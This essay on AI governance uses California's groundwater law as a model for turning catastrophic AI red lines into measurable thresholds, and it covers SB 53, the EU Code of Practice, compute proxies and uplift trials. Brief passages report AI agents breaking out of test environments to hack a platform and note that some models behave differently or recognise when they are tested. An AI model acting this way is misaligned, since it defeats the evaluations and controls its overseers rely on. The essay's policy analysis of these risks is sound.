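# Turning Catastrophic AI Red Lines into Measurable, Enforceable Thresholds: Lessons from California Groundwater

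## What red lines are and how the two regimes work

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a harm, behaviour or capability that governments or developers declare unacceptable whatever the benefit. A threshold is a stated level of something measurable at which a stated action becomes due. In drink-driving law, for example, the red line is that nobody may drive too drunk to control a car. Police cannot measure that at the roadside, so legislators set a blood alcohol limit, in most American states 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood, and made exceeding it grounds for arrest. Blood alcohol is a proxy for the danger, so some drivers are dangerous below the limit and a few are probably fine above it. But a driver can know the limit in advance, an officer can test whether the driver has exceeded it, and a court can throw out a bad reading.

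AI governance has many red lines and few thresholds of that kind. Campaigners looking for a model tend to turn to nuclear power and aviation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, does this. Groundwater is a more modest comparison. In 2014 California set out to turn the phrase "significant and unreasonable" into numbers at individual wells, and it did so largely in public. The analogy to AI fails in several places, but California had to take every step in that process, and the AI debate has yet to take most of them.

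### California's groundwater law

California's legislature passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) during the drought of 2012 to 2016. Groundwater meets about 40 percent of the state's demand in an average year and up to 60 percent in a drought, according to *Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA)*, a brochure from the California Department of Water Resources, which reviews plans under the law. In many places, users had been pumping out more water than rain and rivers put back, which is called overdraft. The Act is meant to end overdraft within 20 years in the 94 of California's 515 groundwater basins that the state ranks as high or medium priority.

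The Act defines success by what must not happen. A basin is sustainable if its managers can keep using the water without causing any of six "undesirable results":

- a chronic lowering of groundwater levels, of a kind that would exhaust the supply if it went on;
- a reduction in the volume of water in storage;
- seawater intrusion into the aquifer;
- degraded water quality, including the spread of contaminant plumes;
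- subsidence, the sinking of the land surface after pumping from beneath it, where this substantially interferes with the use of the land;
- depletion of rivers and other surface water connected to the aquifer, to the harm of those who use it.

Each of these counts only once it is "significant and unreasonable". The Act does not define that threshold, so the basin's own managers must set it and give their reasons. In its draft guidance document, *Sustainable Management Criteria Best Management Practice*, the California Department of Water Resources tells managers to start by assuming that all six apply. Managers of an inland basin can drop seawater intrusion by showing that it does not exist there and could not occur, but steady water levels in recent years are not enough on their own to justify dropping subsidence. The one standing allowance is that a fall in water levels during drought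 is not in itself chronic lowering if the managers make up the loss in other years.

Three sets of public bodies share the work. Groundwater sustainability agencies (local agencies) write and carry out the plans. A county, a local public agency or several of them together can form one. More than 250 existed by June 2017. They can charge fees, pay for projects that put water back underground, and ration pumping. The Department reviews their plans. The most overdrawn basins submitted theirs in 2020 and the rest in 2022, so their 20 years end in 2040 and 2042. The local agencies report every year, and the Department evaluates progress at least every five years. The State Water Resources Control Board (the Board) is the backstop. It can intervene where no local agency covers an area, where a basin has no plan, or where the Department has found the plan inadequate, and it remains involved until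 the local agencies can manage the basin themselves.

In these plans, a *representative monitoring site* is a well or survey point, chosen from the basin's larger network, whose readings represent the area around it. At each site the local agency sets a *minimum threshold*, the number beyond which an undesirable result may follow, and a *measurable objective*, the better condition it is aiming for. The Department's brochure calls these the "limit" and the "goal". In a hypothetical district where household wells reach 200 feet down, the agency might set the minimum threshold at a water level 150 feet below the surface and the measurable objective at 110 feet. That leaves a 40-foot margin for the water level to fall in a drought and recover in wet years.

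The definition of a minimum threshold deliberately uses the word "may", because one bad reading at one well does not have to mean that the basin has failed. Crossing a minimum threshold can indicate a problem by itself or only in combination with others, and the local agency writes the rule for that too. For every minimum threshold, the agency's plan must set out the evidence behind it, how it relates to the thresholds for the other five harms, how it would affect neighbouring basins and people who depend on the water, how it compares with any existing state or federal standard, and how the agency will take the measurement. If a threshold is there to protect shallow household wells, for instance, the Department expects the agency to have looked into how deep those wells are.

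### Thresholds and red lines for AI

AI developers promised thresholds before most governments asked for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Twenty companies have now signed. They promised to state the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a parallel statement agreeing to identify such thresholds themselves.

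The companies keep the promise, to the extent that they do, through safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their own models for severe risks and responding to the results. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks usually use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical one concerns how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

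Campaigners wanted something firmer that applied to all developers. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, a group of nonprofits launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments for an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes, as have over 90 organisations. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". A ban on leaving a nuclear launch decision to an AI system is a line on use, which restricts what people may do with the system. A ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval is a line on behaviour, which restricts how a system is designed, and the developer would have to show before release that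 the system complies. The campaign offers examples of both kinds but endorses none. It leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so it specifies almost none of what a groundwater plan has to contain.

One of the organisers, the nonprofit The Future Society, took up the question of measurement that December, when it brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London. Its account of the session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists ideas that gathered support but does not claim consensus. Some participants proposed that regulators start by measuring whether companies follow their own frameworks, since many of those already contain internal limits. Others thought any numerical limit on the use of AI to improve AI would look arbitrary, because that process is continuous and has already begun.

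Governments have done a good deal since then, mostly by holding more talks. At the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement supporting safe and trustworthy AI but made no binding commitments (The Brussels Times, *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*). In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The same month, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, urged mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and perhaps a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

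On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites a series of incidents as background to the meeting, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Those incidents probably did more than any campaign to bring people to the meeting. The United States told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States did accept a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents.

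The Global Call's deadline is less than a month away, and the agreement it asked for does not exist. At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be late 2027, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is the closest the diplomacy has come to thresholds, but he asked only for a way to measure risks and did not specify what level would cross a red line.

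### The laws behind the frameworks

A few legislatures have given the frameworks some legal weight. The fullest comparison, which runs to June 2026, is CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In December 2026 the position is roughly this:

- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliges developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission scheduled from August 2026.
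- The Act's Code of Practice, in use since 2025, is a voluntary document that spells out how a developer can meet those duties, including by writing a safety framework.
- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It took effect in January 2026. (CSIS gives January 2027, which looks like a confusion with New York.)
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes much the same duty and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

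Both American laws also contain numerical thresholds. They cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These figures determine who the laws apply to, not what a model must never be able to do, though they are easy to mistake for danger thresholds.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier AI developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so enforcement, in the paper's words, "waits on harm".

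### The same design, and where it differs

Groundwater and frontier AI rules both let the regulated party draft its own threshold, and an outsider judges whether it is adequate. California chose this arrangement because its geology varies so much that the state thought local people knew their basins best. EU legislators considered generative AI too new for detailed rules, so they left the detail to a code that companies helped to shape. In both cases, the drafter has the knowledge but also an interest in a lenient threshold. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead the drafting of the EU code and has signed the Global Call, says that companies should not "grade their own homework".

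The two regimes are only loosely alike. A local agency is a public body that limits other people's pumping and must explain how it used public input in drafting its plan, whereas an AI developer sets limits on its own product. Outside review is also much weaker for AI, where it is still partly a hope. The Department can reject a groundwater plan, which opens the way for the Board to intervene. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer need only disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, as CSIS notes. The EU code does call for outside evaluation, with exceptions for a model similar to one already considered safe enough and for a developer who cannot find qualified experts. Illinois has recently approved a bill, S.B. 315, that makes outside evaluation mandatory. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues identified had no power to act on its own findings.

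The two regimes also measure different kinds of things. Two people measuring the depth of water in a well with a tape will get nearly the same answer, and the depth changes smoothly from season to season. A model's ability to help with a weapon can't be measured directly. Testers infer it from the model's performance on tasks, and the result depends on how hard they try to bring out its full ability, an effort known as elicitation. Participants in The Future Society's session also said that some advanced systems already behave differently when they are being observed, a problem that doesn't arise with groundwater.

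Groundwater regulation also moves more slowly than AI development. The Department's guidance gives two readings a year, in spring and autumn, as an example of a monitoring schedule. The Department's own evaluations can be five years apart, and five years ago ChatGPT did not exist. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Within weeks the White House, which opposed most AI regulation, was considering government review of such models before release. By June it had settled for a voluntary scheme. A threshold that takes two years to draft and two more to review, which is quick for groundwater, could arrive several generations of models late.

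SGMA also gives local agencies until the 2040s to eliminate undesirable results, and a water table that has dropped too far can often recover once pumping slows. But the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines are worried about engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, from which there may be no recovery. Some subsidence is permanent too. Once pumping has compacted the clay beneath a canal, later rain will not lift the canal back up. Subsidence therefore offers the most useful lessons for AI in the California record, and the rest of the record deals with a somewhat easier problem.

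Harm from groundwater pumping is also fairly local, and a plan has to show that its thresholds will not stop adjacent basins from meeting theirs. Most frontier AI models come from two countries, but the risks reach every country, and no safety framework has to satisfy the other countries.

In either field, the way from a red line to a rule that someone can enforce runs through the same decisions:

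1. Describe the harm closely enough that somebody could measure it.
2. Choose a proxy where nobody can measure the harm itself, or not in time.
3. Set the number, which California's local agencies and the AI developers have gone about very differently.
4. Write the breach rule: how many readings, where and for how long, count as crossing the line.
5. Monitor, and look for what the monitoring misses.
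6. Watch for thresholds that their drafters have bent to suit themselves.
7. Decide who reviews a threshold and how disputes about it end.
8. Fix in advance what follows a breach or a failed plan.

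## Describing the harm so that it can be measured

Most people in a groundwater basin would agree that household wells should not run dry, but they are less likely to agree on how many dry wells are too many, or whether a well counts as dry if its owner can afford to drill deeper. A regulator has nothing to measure until somebody settles those questions, so California requires local agencies to answer them in writing.

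### What California asks for

The requirement is in section 354.26 of the state's groundwater regulations, which *GSP Emergency Regulations, Article 5 Plan Contents* reproduces ("GSP" stands for groundwater sustainability plan). For each undesirable result, a local agency must describe:

- the cause, meaning the groundwater conditions across the basin that have led to the harm or would lead to it;
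- the criteria for when and where the effects become undesirable, including a quantitative description of the combination of crossed minimum thresholds that would produce "significant and unreasonable" effects;
- the potential effects on people who use the water, on land uses and on property.

The first item ties the harm to something the agency can control, which excludes cases such as a household losing its water because the pump wore out. The last item requires the agency to name who would suffer and how. The criteria connect the two. The agency is supposed to decide which effects it would find intolerable, then work out what water levels would cause them. Local agencies in two basins of the San Joaquin Valley either stopped halfway or worked in the opposite order.

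### Two definitions that failed

In the Tule subbasin, seven local agencies wrote six coordinated plans. In 2020 they defined the undesirable result for falling water levels as a "basin-wide loss of well pumping capacity, which cannot be remedied". Under that definition, every household well in one town could fail without the loss being "basin-wide". An owner can usually remedy a dry well by lowering the pump or drilling deeper, if somebody pays for it, so on a literal reading the undesirable result might never occur. The agencies had listed well failures, higher pumping costs and the cost of deeper wells as possible effects of falling levels, but they had not worked out how large these effects would be or who would bear them.

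The Department sent the plans back in January 2022 and gave the agencies 180 days to fix them. It repeated its instructions when it rejected the second attempt, in *Inadequate Determination of the Revised 2020 Groundwater Sustainability Plans* (2023). It told the agencies to state the water depths at which they expected wells to fail, given how the wells were built, and the depths at which owners would face higher pumping costs or have to lower pumps, deepen wells or drill new ones. It added that agencies elsewhere had used household wells, the shallowest in use, to set a limit on how far the water could fall. An outsider can check a definition built from such facts without having to interpret the word "remedied". For example, if most household wells in an area end at 200 feet and the water is 210 feet down, most of those wells are dry.

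In the revised version, five of the six plans defined the undesirable result as a water level below the minimum threshold at any one monitoring site. This was measurable, but the California Department of Water Resources still rejected it. The agencies had mostly taken their thresholds from a computer model's forecast of water levels, which assumed that overdraft would continue during the transition to 2040. In effect, they had defined harm as water levels falling further than they planned to allow. Department staff found no "nexus" between the forecast levels and the harms that the agencies wanted to avoid. By then the agencies had counted the wells at risk (776 more would be affected at the thresholds, 568 of them household wells) and offered to help owners who applied, but they had still not said which conditions they considered significant and unreasonable.

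The nearby Tulare Lake subbasin had a similar problem with subsidence. Its 2022 plan counted damage to critical infrastructure as undesirable only if retrofitting or replacement became "economically unfeasible". According to the State Water Resources Control Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Probationary Hearing Final Staff Report* (2024), the Department objected that the plan set no limit for what was economically feasible and no tolerable amount of sinking. Either figure would have helped, because a surveyor can measure sinking and an engineer can compare the estimated cost of a repair with a cap. Without them, whether damage counts as undesirable depends on who is paying. A wealthy irrigation district could patch the same canal for decades without the damage meeting the plan's definition.

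Board staff asked the Tulare Lake agencies for a description of the harm detailed enough to derive thresholds from. For falling water levels, they also wanted the agencies to consult water users about the definition and to protect people who drink from wells. Consulting users makes sense because hydrology can show how many wells will fail at a given depth but not how many failures are unreasonable.

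The Tule plans also contain a definition of harm that the Department accepted. Along the Friant-Kern Canal, the agencies set the limit at three feet of subsidence because engineers could not restore the canal's original capacity beyond that point, and because the parties to a legal settlement had agreed to address no more than that. The agencies also based the figure on their forecast to 2040, but in this case they tied it to a specific failure of a specific structure. The Department's remaining concern was that the land around the canal had already sunk 1.5 feet.

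Away from the canal, the same agencies counted subsidence as significant if a structure "cannot reasonably operate" without repair or replacement, and let the local agency judge when that was the case. The Department concluded that it would be "impossible to understand and monitor" whether the plans were working there. The agencies also argued that similar sinking in future would not produce undesirable results, because none had been reported from past sinking in most of the subbasin. Staff rejected this too, partly because the agencies had never identified the effects they were looking for. Anyone who argues that an AI risk is small because nothing has gone wrong so far should have to answer the same objection.

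### Legal definitions of AI catastrophe

Of the AI definitions now in law or official codes, California's SB 53 comes closest to what section 354.26 requires. The wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

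- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both the scale of harm and the conduct. The summary in *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists them as alternatives, which would make expert-level help with a weapon a catastrophic risk even if it could hurt only a few people.

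This definition is easier to apply after a disaster than before one, when a red line has to work. Afterwards, hospitals and coroners can count the injured and the dead, insurers can total the damage, and the developer may have logs of what the model did, though lawyers would still argue over whether two attacks a week apart were a "single incident". Beforehand, an inspector has much less evidence, and the Act gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material" and no test for "expert-level".

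It does give a severity, which legislators changed between drafts. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By the time of the committee's later analysis, it was death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The number 50 is a political choice that someone had to make, just as someone in the Tule subbasin had to decide how many dry wells were too many.

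The choice of causal test also matters. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York's RAISE Act, as then proposed, was narrower because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Suppose a group has worked out every step of an attack but one, and a model supplies the missing step. The model has probably contributed materially to any attack that follows, but it is much harder to show that the attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model.

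SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk to set what a developer's safety framework must cover, but does not forbid creating such a risk. Each developer describes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For now, an inspector could check little more than whether a developer has published a framework and followed it. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stronger federal law, objects that the Act provides no systematic way to check even this, and that a company could comply with a framework that commits it to almost nothing. The text of the Act supports both points.

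The EU's AI Act, by contrast, names risks without attaching figures to them. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under this definition, a model could stop posing a systemic risk merely because newer models had overtaken it, even though it was no safer than before.

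The Code of Practice is more concrete. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on safety ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI), describes them as follows:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
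- *Loss of control*: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

"Significantly" is about as vague here as "significant and unreasonable" is in SGMA, and the Code also leaves the regulated party to define the term. Signatories specify their own criteria for an acceptable risk, according to the summary of commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. An inspector could therefore check that a developer had assessed all four risks, written a scenario for each risk it identified, stated its criteria and followed them. For loss of control, the inspector could also ask the developer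 to demonstrate that staff can shut the model down. But the inspector could not determine from the description of the weapons risk how far a model may lower the barriers.

The chapter does not specify the skills or resources of the "malicious actors" in the weapons risk, but elsewhere it does so for outsiders who might try to steal a model. It describes them as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million, major attack infrastructure and no existing access to the company. A security engineer can design against such a group, and an inspector could hire one to test the defences.

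The example lines offered by the Global Call for AI Red Lines are prohibitions, which the EU's named risks are not, but most are looser in wording. Three of them, slightly condensed, show where an inspector would get stuck:

| Example line | What an inspector could check | What an inspector could not check |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Whether the developer has deployed the system, and how it answers particular questions | How much help counts as facilitating, since textbooks and search engines help too |
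| No development of systems that people cannot terminate immediately if they lose meaningful control | How long a shutdown takes on the developer's own servers | Whether a shutdown would reach stolen copies, or work after a real loss of control |
| No uncontrolled release of cyber agents that find and exploit unknown flaws systematically faster than defenders can patch them | The dates of discovery, attack and repair for flaws that have come to light | How often, and by how much, attackers must win the race before it is "systematic" |

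The World Economic Forum (2025) treats red lines of this kind as a "starting point" for defining unacceptable behaviour. Of the three, the cyber line is the closest to being measurable, because an inspector can date an attack and a patch and see which came first.

### The objection that precise lines miss the point

Some AI researchers doubt that more precision would help. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025: seven who worked at frontier AI companies, four who had previously done so, nine academics, three who worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The questions about red lines covered only one risk, the automation of AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should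 trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is weaker than a ban.

Participants disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. Twenty of the 25 placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, so the disagreement is not simply between people who fear the risk and people who dismiss it. The study is valuable for its arguments rather than as a poll, because the team invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and referrals, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories.

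The best of these came from a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Suppose a government prohibits any model that scores above 90 percent on a certain test of research skill. The rule would be clear, but it would wrongly allow a model that scores 85 and can automate most of its developer's research, and wrongly prohibit one that scores 95 but is useless outside the test.

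Other participants worried that a line drawn too early could block beneficial work, and that one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. One researcher at a frontier company thought AI might pass a fixed capability threshold and prove "not that big of a deal", in which case the ban itself would have done the damage. Another expected verifying compliance to be "a nightmare". Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and one of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make decisions as the technology developed.

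The usual reply is that nobody can enforce a line without defining it, and the Department's finding about subsidence away from the Friant-Kern Canal supports this. Transparency rules need definitions too, because a company that must report progress in automating research has to know what counts as progress, and a regulator has to know when a report is missing. Mistakes in those definitions probably do less harm than mistakes in a ban. A former frontier-company researcher in the study by Field and colleagues called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems about right.

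Still, the forecaster's objection is a good one, and the Tule agencies' second attempt is an example of what the forecaster predicts. The agencies replaced a vague harm with an exact number that was no longer connected to the harm. The Department could see this because section 354.26 required the agencies to describe the harm as well as the number, so reviewers could compare them. An AI rule could work the same way, with a written description of the feared harm next to each threshold and someone required to check that the threshold still fits. Thresholds could still drift away from the harms, but reviewers would be able to see it.

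AI reviewers would find it harder than groundwater reviewers to check a definition of harm. California has thousands of well records that include depths, and many wells have already failed, so reviewers can compare a definition with what happened to real households. No AI model has yet helped anyone kill thousands of people, so a description of that harm has to rest on scenarios and expert judgement.

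### Rewriting one red line

The Global Call's example red line on weapons of mass destruction, narrowed to biology, would prohibit deploying an AI system that facilitates the development of a biological weapon. This rule would draw little objection, but hardly any inspector could apply it. Existing laws and codes contain much of what it lacks.

A description of the harm should specify both the developer who must obey the rule and the person whom the model might help. The second matters because a model that would greatly improve an amateur's chances may add little for a state laboratory with trained virologists. The EU Code describes model thieves by their skill, time, money and what they already have, and the person whom the model might help can be described the same way.

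The prohibited act also needs a narrower definition than "facilitates", which would cover a model that formats a bibliography for a weapons scientist. SB 53 refers to "creation or release", and a rule could require that the user would have failed at both without the model and succeeded at both with it. SB 53 also sets a severity threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Any rule needs such a number, though a regulator worried only about pandemics would choose a far larger one.

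The comparison is the hardest part. The threshold should measure uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the person could have done anyway. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Without that qualifier, developers could compare each new model with the AI models already on the market, and each release could add a little danger without adding enough to cross the line. A fixed comparison date helps for the same reason. The Tule agencies used 1 January 2015 as their baseline and did not count wells that had already lost water by then.

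With all this put in, the line might read:

> No developer may release an AI model that would enable a person with a biology degree, no experience of handling dangerous pathogens, six months and $50,000 to make and release a biological agent capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, if that person could not have done so using sources, other than AI models, that were public on 1 January 2022.

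The degree, time, budget and date are illustrations, and experts would argue about each of them. But these terms are specific enough to test, because an inspector could recruit people who fit the description, give them the permitted sources and hold them to the budget.

The new wording also covers less than the fear behind it. It leaves out trained virologists, who might do far more damage with less help, and thieves who take a model before its release. A regulator would need further red lines for them, much as SGMA has six undesirable results instead of one. The rule would also have to state what chance of success is too high, because "enable" does not specify one. If a model gave each person the wording does cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of success where they had none before, and 10,000 of them tried, about ten would succeed.

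Even then, nobody could run the obvious test, because it would mean asking people to make a biological weapon and seeing whether they succeeded. Evaluators have to measure something else instead.

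## Choosing what to measure in place of the harm

Groundwater managers have a milder version of the same difficulty. Nobody can directly measure how much water a river has lost to nearby pumping, because that requires knowing how much the river would have carried without the pumping. Other harms, such as a household's well running dry, are easy to measure, but only after the rule has failed to prevent them. So groundwater agencies and AI evaluators both measure something earlier in the chain of causes. Their choice is a compromise between what a regulator worries about and what somebody can measure early and cheaply and outsiders can check.

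### What groundwater agencies measure

The rules are in the California Code of Regulations' *Minimum Thresholds*, section 354.28, which specifies what an agency must put a number on for each of the six harms:

| Harm | What the agency puts a number on |
|---|---|
| Falling water levels | The height of the groundwater at a given place |
| Loss of storage | The total volume that users can withdraw from the basin |
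| Seawater intrusion | The position of a line on the map joining points of equal chloride concentration |
| Degraded water quality | The number of supply wells, the volume of water or the area in which a contaminant exceeds a chosen concentration |
| Subsidence | The rate and extent of sinking |
| Depletion of rivers | The rate or volume of water lost because of pumping |

Some of these are ordinary measurements. A technician can lower a tape into a well or send a water sample to a laboratory. Surveyors can measure how far the ground has sunk by returning to the same points year after year, and radar satellites can measure it across the whole basin. But an agency has to calculate river depletion, and the regulations require it to describe the computer model, or equally effective method, that it used.

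Water level is usually the cheapest thing to measure, so the regulations let an agency use it as the threshold for several harms. The agency must first show that the level is a "reasonable proxy" for the other harms, "supported by adequate evidence", which in practice means evidence that the level and each of those harms move together.

Showing that groundwater levels track the harm is fairly easy for lost storage. Suppose that a tenth of an aquifer's volume is water that will drain out when the level drops. If the level falls ten feet beneath 1,000 acres, the basin has lost about 1,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot would cover one acre to a depth of one foot). The connection is looser for subsidence, because thick clay can keep compacting for years after the water level stops falling. An agency that watched only its wells could record steady levels while a canal kept sinking. A contaminant can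 also spread towards a drinking-water well with hardly any change in level. An agency that wants to rely on a single measurement therefore has to show that it works for each harm. It is sensible to put that burden on the agency, and proxies for AI harms need the same scrutiny.

### Training compute

The easiest AI proxy to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have to budget for it, so they know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and a regulator can apply a threshold before the model exists. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI until President Trump revoked it.

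The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds affects which models are covered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 and an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. Both are over the European threshold and under the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is under both at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a sixth of the estimate for the original GPT-4, yet it beat that model on most standard tests. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

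A model can also use computing power after training, while it works on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would fall below both thresholds, and none of the compute thresholds that the paper reviews include the computing a model does in use. Fine-tuning a smaller model can have a similar effect, whether or not the developer is trying to avoid the rule.

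European legislators allowed for updates to their figure but set no formula for them. There is also no independent technical check on the compute that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The AI Act takes a similar approach. Crossing its compute threshold triggers extra duties rather than a ban, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users.

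### Test scores

Tests measure what a model can do rather than what went into it. Once a model exists, a developer can run most of them in hours or days, and an outsider with access can repeat them.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A regulator who had set a threshold at expert performance on that test would have had to act. But the red line at the end of the last section concerned whether a person with no experience of dangerous pathogens could make and release one, and the test does not include beginners. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

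Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that test results should be treated as a sign that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Participants also worried that the best models now score too highly on many tests for the results to distinguish between them, that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and that developers report results in formats too varied to compare. They thought tests should be built around particular scenarios, and welcomed the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges", which are closer to real networks.

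### Trials with people

A human uplift trial tests people using a model, not just the model itself. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the tools they would have had anyway, then compare how the two groups do. People use the word "uplift" in different ways, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify a study's design or exactly what the researchers are estimating.

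*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols or teacher, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

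Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

There were only nine successes in total, too few to show whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI still got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group was 1.32 times as likely to finish the core sequence, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI could therefore have made people somewhat less likely to finish, or more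 than twice as likely.

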